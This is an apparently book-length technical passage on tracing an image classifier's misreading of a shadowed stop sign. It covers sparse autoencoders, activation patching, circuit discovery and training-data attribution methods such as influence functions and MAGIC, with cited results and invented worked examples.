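An investigator has to identify the network's features before tracing the error through them, because one feature can involve many units. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. The investigator compares the features of the shadowed image with those of the same image without the shadow, copies activations from one run into the other to see what changes, and then looks for the circuit, the connected parts of the network that carried the effect. These methods can show which features carried the shadow's effect to the label. There is less reason to trust a circuit as an explanation of an error, because most tests of circuits measure only how well they preserve correct answers.

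### Training a sparse autoencoder

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential early use of the method, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer language model. The method works in much the same way on images. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied it to a convolutional network that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families.

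The last feature layer of that network has 768 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7. Every one of the 49 positions therefore supplies a list x of 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns this list into 8,192 feature activations z, then tries to rebuild the list from them:

z = ReLU( W₁ · x + b₁ )

x̂ = W₂ · z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights to minimise this loss:

loss = mean of (x̂ − x)² + λ · mean of |z|

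The first part penalises differences between the rebuilt list and the original. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero at any one position. Sharma set λ to 0.01. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature in the layer's activations.

For the small sign classifier, the pooled output of the second convolutional layer would contain 64 lists of 32 numbers per photograph, so the roughly 39,000 training images in GTSRB would give about 2.5 million lists.

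The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose a list contains a single feature at a strength of 1, and the feature's direction has length 1. Without the averaging, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the strength the autoencoder outputs. This loss is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.2, the autoencoder outputs 0.9 instead of 1. A newer design, the k-sparse autoencoder, avoids the penalty by keeping only the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

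### What autoencoders found in InceptionV1

The curve-detecting units in InceptionV1 miss curves at certain orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and found features that respond to curves at several of these orientations. Computer-drawn curves activated the new features where no single unit responded, so the network was already representing these curves in mixtures of units.

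One polysemantic unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an artifact of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. The feature for both orientations became weaker and the other two became stronger, which supports the suspicion. It also means that the features an investigator finds depend partly on λ, which is chosen by hand.

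Another of Gorton's features responds to gradual changes in brightness, like those at the soft edge of a shadow. Earlier researchers could not classify the unit that contributes most to this feature. The autoencoder split that unit into features for brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrasts and more complex patterns. Gorton offers all these results as examples, not as a systematic measurement.

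Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied five later layers, keeping 32 active features per position. In one chain, features for animals facing left and right feed a feature for animal faces in the next layer, and that feature feeds features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. An investigator would hope to find a similar chain from the shadow's edge to the speed-limit logit. But the animal chain is a single example, and Bozoukov did not measure how much it contributes to any prediction.

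Bozoukov chose the k-sparse design partly to avoid dead features, which rarely activate. In one large autoencoder for a language model, only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

### Lost information and unstable features

An autoencoder never rebuilds a layer perfectly. Sharma's left only about 0.2% of the variance unexplained. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders on two vision transformers, and these left between 4.5% and 10.5% unexplained.

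*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that in some models a single component dominates the activations, so an autoencoder that reproduces it well can score well despite substantial error in everything else. Suppose one component accounts for 95% of the variance, and the autoencoder captures it exactly but loses 40% of the rest. The total loss is only 2%, although the autoencoder has missed much of what distinguishes one image from another. The first check on the case image is therefore to run the network on the rebuilt activations without changing any feature, because with a margin of −1, the rebuilding alone might change the label.

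Features also vary between training runs. Li trained five autoencoders on the same activations from different random starts and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the other runs. Li then removed a feature from the transformer, recorded the change δ in the output, did the same with its counterpart to get δ′, and compared the two:

error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A counterpart that changed the output in the right direction but only half as much would barely pass.

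| Transformer layer and number of features | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, middle layer, 6,144 features | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, late layer, 6,144 features | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, late layer, 3,072 features | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the counterparts, so the matches that did pass were not due to chance. Replacing a feature with up to eight features from the other run hardly raised the pass rate, so the failures don't seem to come mainly from one autoencoder splitting a feature that another keeps whole.

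Li used transformers and only 4,000 training images per setting, so the rates for a convolutional sign classifier could be quite different. Still, a "shadow edge" feature from one autoencoder could be an accident of its training. Training several autoencoders and keeping only the effects that recur would guard against this. Picking the features with the largest effects would not, because *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that those features often vary from run to run in the affected models.

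### Comparing the case image with its twin

The twin shows the same sign in the same place, so the investigator can compare the two photographs position by position. The features whose activations changed most may not be the ones that changed the label. Attribution patching quickly estimates a feature's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the margin. The numbers below continue the invented example, with activations summed over all positions.

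| Feature | Twin | Case image | Margin change per unit | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright strokes of letters | 5 | 2 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| Slanting border between light and dark | 0 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Dark red paint | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | | | | −1.6 |
| Total | | | | −4.0 |

The dark-paint feature changed as much as the other two but has no estimated effect on the margin. The feature names are guesses based on the images that activate each one. Sharma found that none of the eight aircraft features chosen for close study responded to only one part. A landing-gear feature, for example, sometimes responded to engines.

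### Patching the activations

An estimate from gradients can be wrong for a change as large as a shadow, so the next step is to make the change and run the rest of the network. This is activation patching. To restore a group of features, the investigator adds the difference between the two runs to the case image's activations h:

patched h = h(case) + Σ ( aᵢ(twin) − aᵢ(case) ) · fᵢ

The sum includes only the features in the group, where aᵢ is the activation of feature i and fᵢ is its direction. Everything else stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

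Suppose that restoring the letter strokes and the slanting border together raises the margin from −1 to +1.4. The twin's margin is +3, so the patch recovers this share of the gap:

( 1.4 − (−1) ) / ( 3 − (−1) ) = 2.4 / 4 = 60%

This shows that restoring the group is enough to correct this network's label for this photograph, even while the rest of the layer stays in its shadowed state. It doesn't show that the group was necessary for the error, or that the other features account for the remaining 40%. To help answer both questions, the investigator patches in the opposite direction, putting the group's shadowed activations into the twin, whose margin starts at +3.

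| Twin's margin after the reverse patch | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| +0.6 | The effects add up, and the group accounts for 60% of the gap |
| +2.6 | Other features can largely replace the group |
| −1 | The other features help only when the group is intact |

In the second case, the twin loses only 0.4 points, although restoring the same group in the case image gained 2.4. The other features act as a backup path. Backups can also be in later layers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) explains that some components of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, copy a name into the output, and that when researchers disable these components, others do a similar job.

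*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example of a stranger interaction, in which three components hold the values x₂, x₁ and x₁, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output always equals x₂. Removing either copy alone makes some outputs wrong, but removing both makes none wrong. Someone who removed components one at a time would conclude that all three are essential.

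Patching also creates a mixture of shadowed and unshadowed activations that perhaps no photograph would produce, and the network may respond to it oddly. Restoring random groups of features with similar changes in activation provides a control. If these groups also recover half of the gap, the chosen group has no special role in the error.

Single features usually have small effects. Sharma tested each of eight aircraft features on the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly, and also blurred those patches in the photographs.

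| Change | Average fall in margin | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature set to zero everywhere | 0.113 | 0% |
| Strongest position blurred in the photograph | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Larger area around it blurred | 4.909 | 22% |
| Equally large random area blurred | 1.106 | 4.5% |

Blurring an area damages every feature there, so it does more harm than removing one. Still, the comparison shows that a feature can mark an important part of the image while carrying little of the evidence itself. If the effects added up, about 35 features at 0.113 points each would have to change to produce the four-point fall in the worked example. Patching features in groups therefore makes more sense than looking for a single "shadow feature".

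### Searching for a circuit

Patching one layer doesn't show how its effect reaches the output. To trace that path, the investigator restores a group of features in an early layer while holding selected later features at their shadowed values. If most of the recovery disappears, most of the effect passed through those later features. The investigator repeats this from layer to layer to build up a circuit.

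Programs can also search for circuits by removing filters. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tested this on the small German sign classifier, which has 48 convolutional filters. The program sets each filter to zero in turn, from the last layer to the first, and leaves it out if the true class's logit stays within a tolerance on three sample images. The search took about a tenth of a second and kept 29 filters on average.

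A verification program then checked whether each circuit stayed within the tolerance for every image whose pixel values were all within 0.001 of a sample's. Only 27.6% of the circuits passed. When the search required such a proof before each removal, all the resulting circuits passed. They were hardly bigger, at about 30 filters, but each took around 16 minutes to find.

Those guarantees would not help much with the case image. A shadow changes pixels by far more than 0.001. The tolerance was five logit points, which is more than the four-point gap in the worked example, although a real network's logits may be on a larger scale. The researchers also used only signs that the network had classified correctly, and a circuit with 30 of the 48 filters isn't much simpler than the network.

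### Reading spurious cues from the weights

A different search looks for spurious cues without starting from an error. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to predict the output of part of each transformer layer from sparse features in that layer and earlier ones. Its fixed weights show how strongly one feature feeds another. Because unrelated features can have large weights between them through interference, the researchers multiply each weight by how often both features are active:

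strength(s → t) = P(s and t both active) · ( dₛ · eₜ )

Here dₛ is the sum of what feature s adds to the layers between features s and t, and eₜ is the direction that activates feature t.

To test these strengths, they took the ten features most strongly connected to each of 50 ImageNet classes and replaced their activations with averages. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while doing the same to random features did not lower it. The program then searches for features that feed a class strongly but seldom occur with it. It found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found with human help. A person still has to look at pictures to name each feature.

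In a set of bird images where the background usually matches the species, the researchers used circuits from individual images to find features that differed between land and water scenes. Suppressing these features raised accuracy on waterbirds shown on land from 48% to 71%, whereas suppressing random active features lowered it to 22%.

The search misses misleading features that are strong and often occur with a class, because it treats them as genuine causes. If nearly all speed-limit signs in a training set stood in the shade, the search would treat shade as part of what makes a sign a speed-limit sign. It could flag shade only if shade were fairly rare among those signs. The search also depends on the structure of transformers, so a convolutional sign classifier would need a different version.

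### Why circuits change with the example images

Many methods find the circuit for a class by scoring every channel on a set of example images and keeping the highest-scoring fraction. Swapping a few images can move channels near the cutoff in or out of the circuit. If several of the example stop signs stand in front of trees, a channel that responds to leaves may enter the stop-sign circuit, then drop out with a different set of images.

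*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a vote. The program drops each example image with a probability of 60%, finds a circuit from the images that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a channel as part of the circuit if more than 95% of runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than 95% exclude it. Otherwise, the program abstains and leaves the channel out.

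The guarantee holds because any one image is present in only 40% of the runs, so swapping it can change the vote by at most 40 points. A vote above 95% therefore stays above 55%, which is still a majority. Two swaps could affect 64% of the runs, so with these settings the guarantee covers only one added, removed or replaced image. Other settings can cover more changes but require more example images.

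Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each circuit, they set all channels outside it to zero and measured accuracy on pictures of that class. The table gives the best results for ResNet-101. ImageNet-C contains artificially degraded pictures, including blurred ones, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers.

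| Test pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits | Channels kept, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% and 34% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% and 42% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% and 34% |

Certified circuits in ResNet-50 also matched or exceeded the best accuracy of ordinary ones. The channels the program abstained on often responded to things that appear alongside the class, such as hands and wrists in pictures of digital watches. Reusing some calculations kept the time for 1,000 runs to about 2.4 times that of a single run.

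The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the test for each circuit uses only pictures of that circuit's own class. A circuit that always output "stop" would score 100% on stop signs. Removing the channels that support other classes could raise the score in the same way.

High accuracy is also the wrong goal for explaining an error. On ImageNet-A, the full network misclassified about 93% of the pictures and the certified circuits about 6%. The circuits therefore reproduced at most about one in fifteen of the network's errors, even if they made no others. A certified stop-sign circuit might well label the case image "stop", which would leave the misreading unexplained.

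### Whether circuits reproduce errors

A circuit that explains a misreading should give the same wrong answer as the full network. Zhang and colleagues tested this on language models. In their main task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Anna. The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences.

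The researchers tested a circuit that people had worked out by hand and three kinds that programs had found. They replaced all activations outside each circuit with averages, then measured how well the circuit agreed with the full model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

| Circuit | Same answer when the model was right | Same answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
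| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Guessing at random between the two names would have reproduced half of the errors. The circuits reproduced fewer because they mostly gave the right name where the model had given the wrong one. The training goal for all three programs was to match the model's actual output, not the correct answers, so it doesn't explain the gap. Replacing the activations outside the circuit in a different way raised the best result to 51.4%.

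The gap appeared in many settings, including multiple-choice science questions, but not in all of them. In a task about documenting Python code, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

Circuits may reproduce errors poorly partly because errors are rare in the examples used to find them, but that can't be the whole explanation. In one science test, 38.4% of the examples were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections preserved 80.3% of the model's correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. For GPT-2 small, giving errors half the total weight in the ACDC search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

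Another possible reason is that errors tend to have small margins, so slight differences between the circuit and the model can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally small margins, some gaps in agreement shrank or disappeared. In a science test with Llama 3.1, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. But the gaps remained in the name task. The case image has a margin of only −1, so a circuit could fail to reproduce its label for either reason.

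The researchers recovered much of the missing explanation by adding the outputs of more attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, to the hand-built circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and simply raising the score of the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

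The extension reproduced 137 additional errors. In 107 of them, the circuit gave the correct name when the researchers replaced the information from the object word (the ball in the example) with information from the word "snack". The object had helped to cause these mistakes even though it has no bearing on which name is right, just as a shadow might cause a network to misread a road sign. When the researchers made the same replacement but held the outputs of one group of heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared, so the object's influence had passed largely through those heads.

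These results come from language models, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent test on an image classifier. In the closest work, Suhail and colleagues used image masks to examine two misclassified photographs, though their method can also find circuits. For a wooden toilet seat labelled "paint brush", the mask covered little except the decorative print on the seat. This suggests which pixels mattered, but doesn't show whether a circuit would make the same mistake.

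A test on sign classifiers would be easy to design. Researchers would find circuits as usual, run them on misread signs, and count how often they gave the same wrong label as the full network, out of 43 possible labels. They would compare this with the circuits' agreement with the network on correctly read signs that had equally small margins. The main obstacle is a shortage of errors, since a network that is 99.5% accurate misreads only about 63 of the 12,630 GTSRB test images. Adding realistic shadows to the test signs would produce more errors, and these would be more like the case image.

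## Tracing the error to the training images

Features and circuits can show how the network turned a shadow into the wrong label, but not why the network had those features. It learned them from its training set, which for a GTSRB classifier is about 39,000 labelled photographs. Training data attribution estimates how the margin of the case image would change if certain training images had been absent. The methods have improved greatly since 2017, but they all score images that were in the training set, and the error may come from a lack of images that should have been there.

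### Retraining without the images

The direct method is to delete the suspected images, retrain the network and measure the new margin. Testing one group of suspected images takes one extra training run, but finding them this way takes a separate run for every training image. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) calls this prohibitive for large datasets. If the sign classifier took ten minutes to train, 39,000 runs would take about nine months.

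Even then, the effect of a single image might be too small to detect. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a network on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, then continued training for two more passes without removing any images. This lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised the loss on another by 0.066. Deleting one training image would probably have a much smaller effect, so the changes caused by further training can hide it.

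### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting an image without retraining. The method comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to neural networks. It calculates how the trained weights would respond if a training image z counted slightly less in the loss, then extends that response in a straight line to complete removal. For the margin m of the case image, the estimate is:

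change in m without z ≈ (1/n) · ∇m · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training images, and ∇L(z) is the direction in which the weights would move to raise the loss on z. Removing z lets the weights move that way, limited only by the loss on the other images. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the training set. It measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction, and the sharper the curve, the less the weights move. The gradient ∇m converts the change in weights into a change in the margin.

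For the small sign classifier, H would have about 75 billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and ∇m directly, once for each test image. Each training image then requires only its own gradient and the dot product of that gradient with the result.

Influential training images can look different from the test image. Koh and Liang examined a network that separated dogs from fish and found that some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were pictures of dogs. An investigator who searched the training set only for signs that resemble the case image could therefore miss influential images.

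To check the estimates, the researchers removed handwritten digits one at a time from the training set of a convolutional network with 2,616 weights. For the 100 most influential digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But the small sign classifier has about a hundred times as many weights, and the researchers continued training from the finished network after each removal instead of retraining from scratch.

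### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither is normally true of a deep network. Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates with the actual effect of removing training images, for networks of different depths. They used the 40 most influential training images for each test image. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

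| Network | Digits, test image with the highest loss | CIFAR-10, test image with the highest loss | CIFAR-10, test image with a middling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one test image, so the exact values are uncertain, but accuracy falls with depth in all three columns. For two ImageNet test images, the correlations were below 0.15. They may be low partly because the retraining was noisy, rather than because the estimates were wrong.

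Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from new random weights, while the formula starts from the finished network.
- Programs add a damping term to make H invertible, which also keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its lowest point, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
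- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The program only approximates the product with H⁻¹.

The first three parts caused most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead estimate, fairly accurately, what would happen if the finished network forgot an image while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. This estimate is useful for finding mislabelled images, but it doesn't establish whether a network trained without the image would have misread the stop sign.

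### Gradient similarity, datamodels and TRAK

A cheaper method leaves out H and compares two gradients, one for the training image and one for the case image with its true label, "stop":

similarity(z, case) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(case) / ( ‖∇L(z)‖ ‖∇L(case)‖ )

A small training step on z would lower the loss on the case image if the similarity is positive and raise it if the similarity is negative, in which case z is harmful. The similarity describes one further step by the finished network, not the many thousands of steps that produced it. *dattri* (2024), a paper on a software library for data attribution, explains that a related method called TracIn covers more of the training by combining several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved along the way.

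Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, start from retraining instead. A program trains many networks on random subsets of the images and records the output of each network for the test image. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of images present:

predicted margin = b + Σ cᵢ · (1 if image i is present, otherwise 0)

The coefficient cᵢ is the score of image i. The scores come from real training runs, but separating the effects of tens of thousands of images takes a very large number of runs.

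TRAK, a method from 2023, was designed to get similar predictions from only a few networks. It approximates each trained network's output as a linear function of its weights, uses random projection to reduce each gradient to a short list of numbers, and averages the results over the networks. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of gradients, one for each image in each network.

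### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence of each image exactly instead of approximating it from the finished network. They give every training image a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the image counts normally and 0 if it is absent. Training then becomes a long chain of steps, each of which depends on these weights:

next state = update( current state, Σ wᵢ · ∇L(zᵢ) )

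The state includes the network's weights and anything else the training program carries forward. The sum runs over the images used in that step. Ordinary backpropagation stops at the network's first layer, but MAGIC continues back through the training run, from the last step to the first, and adds up the effect of each wᵢ along the way. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the program saves a few and recalculates the others as needed.

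The result is the derivative of the chosen output with respect to every wᵢ. If the output is the margin of the case image, the prediction for a training set without a group of images is:

m(without the group) ≈ m(all images) − Σ ∂m/∂wᵢ

The sum covers the images in the group. One backward pass therefore gives a prediction for any group the investigator wants to try.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of images from CIFAR-10, retrained a small convolutional network (ResNet-9) on the rest, and compared the true losses with those MAGIC predicted. When they removed 1% of the images, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. The correlation fell as they removed more images, because the true loss curves away from MAGIC's linear prediction.

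Part of this advantage may come from the choice of test. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the images, so only the training set varied. TRAK averages over several networks, so it estimates how a typical network would respond, not this particular one. But for the case image, we need to explain the behaviour of one particular network.

A MAGIC calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the network once, and it must be repeated for each prediction. For a single prediction on CIFAR-10, TRAK and EK-FAC (a fast version of influence functions) took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But their running time hardly grows with the number of predictions, so they become faster than MAGIC for large batches. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights wᵢ, which standard procedures often don't. One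 workaround is to start the calculation after the first few hundred training steps, but the scores then leave out whatever the network learned from the images in those steps.

Using MAGIC on all of the roughly 63 test errors of a 99.5% accurate sign classifier would take as much computation as 190 to 315 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for such batches. It treats the scores as a table with a row for each prediction and a column for each training image. A single backward pass can compute any weighted sum of rows as easily as one row. The paper's program, SPELL, chooses sums that carry information about many predictions at once, then estimates each row from the results.

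For 500 predictions by a ResNet-9, with 1% of the images removed, the results were as follows:

| Method | Backward passes | Average rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC on the first 50 predictions, used to estimate the rest | 50 | 0.22 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC on every prediction | 500 | 0.91 |

SPELL also needs a forward pass through training for each backward pass, so counting only the backward passes overstates how much computation it saves. SPELL might help find groups of sign errors that share a source in the training data. For a single misread sign, it has no advantage over full MAGIC, which is far more accurate.

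### Which part of a training image mattered

A high score for a training image doesn't show what the network learned from it. A shaded speed limit sign could have contributed to the misreading through its shadow, its digits or the trees behind it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to regions of individual training images. They calculate the gradient similarity between the test image and a training image, then find how that similarity would change with each pixel of the training image:

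pixel score = ∂ similarity(z, test image) / ∂ (pixel of z)

They smooth the scores with SmoothGrad, using 50 noisy copies of the training image. The same training image can produce different maps for different test images. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the person stood out when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog.

In one of their examples, a ResNet-18 labelled a photograph of a sheep as "dog". The two most harmful training images were a picture of a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep, and a picture of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog. This is a plausible account of the error, but the researchers don't report retraining the network without the two pictures to see whether the label changed.

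In their other example, the network misreads a photograph because a cue is missing from it. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of every training picture of a sheep and left the pictures of cows unchanged. The network learned to use the square, so it labelled many sheep without one as cows. A Grad-CAM heatmap of one such sheep mainly highlighted the animal, and no heatmap of that photograph could have highlighted the missing square. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the heatmaps of these images highlighted the squares.

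A sign classifier could fail in the same way. If most stop signs in its training set had a sticker in one corner, it might misread a shadowed stop sign without one. An investigator who examined only that image might blame the shadow.

When Bacha and George put the red square on a larger share of the sheep pictures, the network relied on it more and the maps gave it more importance. This makes it less likely that the maps highlighted the square only because it was conspicuous, though they are gradient heatmaps, which tend to highlight such patches.

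They also ran a numerical check, which they describe as masking training images and retraining. They took 1,000 pairs, each with a test image and a helpful image that the network had not trained on. In each helpful image they kept only the highest-scoring pixels, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the finished network on the result for a single step. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The difference was no longer clear once they kept 70%. The maps therefore identify pixels that matter for the next training step, but a single step is much weaker evidence about the original training run than retraining from the start would be.

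### Choices that change the ranking

Two attribution methods can disagree even if both are exact. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that each method makes three choices: which output to explain, what to do to the training image, and how the network then responds. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could calculate the true answers.

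Changing any one of the choices could change the ranking of the training images. Explaining the logit of the true class gave a noticeably different ranking from explaining the loss. Removing an image gave a different ranking from increasing its weight. A ranking based on one training step was almost unrelated to one based on letting the weights settle into a new optimum, as influence functions assume. Bacha and George's method and an influence function could therefore rank the suspect images completely differently without an error in either.

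The choice of output also has practical effects. Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked all the training images by how much they harmed predictions on a set of correctly labelled ones. The table shows what share of the tenth ranked most harmful had wrong labels, compared with the 20% expected from picking images at random.

| Method | Explaining the loss | Explaining the true class's logit | Explaining the margin |
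|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence function | 65% | 49% | 78% |

No output was best for every method. For the case image, the margin between "stop" and "speed limit" is the natural choice because it matches the question, but given these results, it may not produce the most accurate ranking.

Whether to remove single images or groups also matters, especially in GTSRB, where each track contains 30 frames of the same sign. Deleting one frame leaves 29 others that have nearly the same effect on the network, so each frame may score close to zero even if the frames together had a large effect. It makes more sense to remove the whole track.

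Adding up the scores of individual training images can seriously underestimate the effect of removing them as a group. Suppose a model has one weight, which training sets to the average of five zeros and five tens, or 5. An influence function predicts that removing one ten changes the weight by (5 − 10)/10 = −0.5. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects each score for the fact that the remaining items constrain the model less than the full set did. In this example, the correction divides by nine instead of ten.

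| Numbers removed | True change | Influence function | Rescaled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ten | −0.56 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| All five tens | −5.00 | −2.50 | −2.78 |

The correction is exact for one number but hardly helps with five, because all five change the weight in the same direction. In tests on pictures, text and sound, where the researchers removed up to 5% of the training data, the rescaled scores were much more accurate than the ordinary ones. The theory behind the rescaled scores assumes that different items mostly change the weights in different directions, which might not be true of forty shaded speed limit signs. The tests also used simple linear classifiers on top of fixed features, so they don't show how well the method works when the whole network is retrained.

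Training on the same images twice can produce two different networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the training data affects the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. Some images change this distribution without changing its average. Suppose half the networks trained on the full set give the case image a margin of −3 and the other half give it +1. If every network trained without certain images gives it −1, the average stays the same, but the share of networks that misread the sign rises from half to all.

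An investigator therefore has to decide whether to explain this network or how networks trained on these images usually behave. MAGIC explains this network. To explain the usual behavior, the investigator could repeat MAGIC for networks with different random starts and average the predictions, which would take several times as much computation.

### Images that were never there

Suppose MAGIC ranks the training images for the case image, and the 40 most harmful ones all show shaded speed limit signs. Their scores predict that removing them would raise the margin by 0.5. The investigator retrains the network without them, keeping the starting weights and the order of the other images as close to the original as possible. The investigator then tries adding images instead of removing them.

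| Training set | Margin of the case image |
|---|---|
| Original | −1 |
| Without the 40 shaded speed limit signs | −0.5 |
| With 200 unshaded stop signs added | −0.8 |
| With 200 shaded stop signs added | +0.9 |

In this invented case, the attribution correctly identified 40 images that contributed to the error, but the network would have misread the sign without them. Adding shaded stop signs corrects the label, and the row above it shows that simply having more stop signs accounts for only 0.2 points of the improvement. The main problem was a shortage of shaded stop signs, one of the three possible explanations of a shadow error. No ranking of the original images could have listed the missing ones.

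Koh and Liang deliberately created a shortage like this in medical records. Their data covered 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital soon after treatment. The researchers deleted the records of 20 children who had not returned. A simple model trained on the remaining records then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set.

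For one such child, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Three of them pushed the prediction toward the wrong answer, and the fourth, who had not returned to hospital, pushed it toward the right one. The 20 children Koh and Liang had deleted had no influence scores. An investigator who did not know about the deletion would have had to notice that very few children were having a very large effect, and infer that the data should have included more.

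The same clue might appear for the case image. If the training set contains three shaded stop signs and they have by far the highest helpful scores, the network was probably trained on too few of them. If the training set contains none, the most helpful images would be ordinary stop signs, and nothing in the ranking would suggest a shortage.

Adding images to the training set can also mislead. Training on the case image with the correct label would very likely make its margin positive, but would not show that the training set lacked anything in general. The added photographs should therefore show other physical signs, under shadows of different shapes.

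In principle, MAGIC can help choose which photographs to add. An investigator could include candidate photographs in the calculation with a weight of zero, and the derivatives would predict the effect of adding each one. But Ilyas and Engstrom tested only removals, and a straight-line estimate may be poor for 200 similar additions. MAGIC also can't score a photograph that nobody has supplied, so the reason to try shaded stop signs has to come from elsewhere, such as the finding that the network reads the case image correctly once the shadow is gone.

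## Repairing the network and checking the diagnosis

In the worked example, adding 200 photographs of shaded stop signs to the training set raised the margin of the case image from −1 to +0.9. A repair like this also tests the diagnosis, because investigators who have found the real cause should be able to predict, before retraining, which change will correct the case image and which similar images it will and won't correct.

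### Writing down the predictions first

The three explanations of a shadow error lead to different predictions. The ones below come from reasoning, not from published results.

| Images added to the training set | Shade went with speed-limit signs | Shaded stop signs were rare | Edges activate unrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded stop signs | Corrects the case image | Corrects it | Corrects it |
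| Shaded signs of other classes, except speed limits | Corrects it | Little effect | Some effect |
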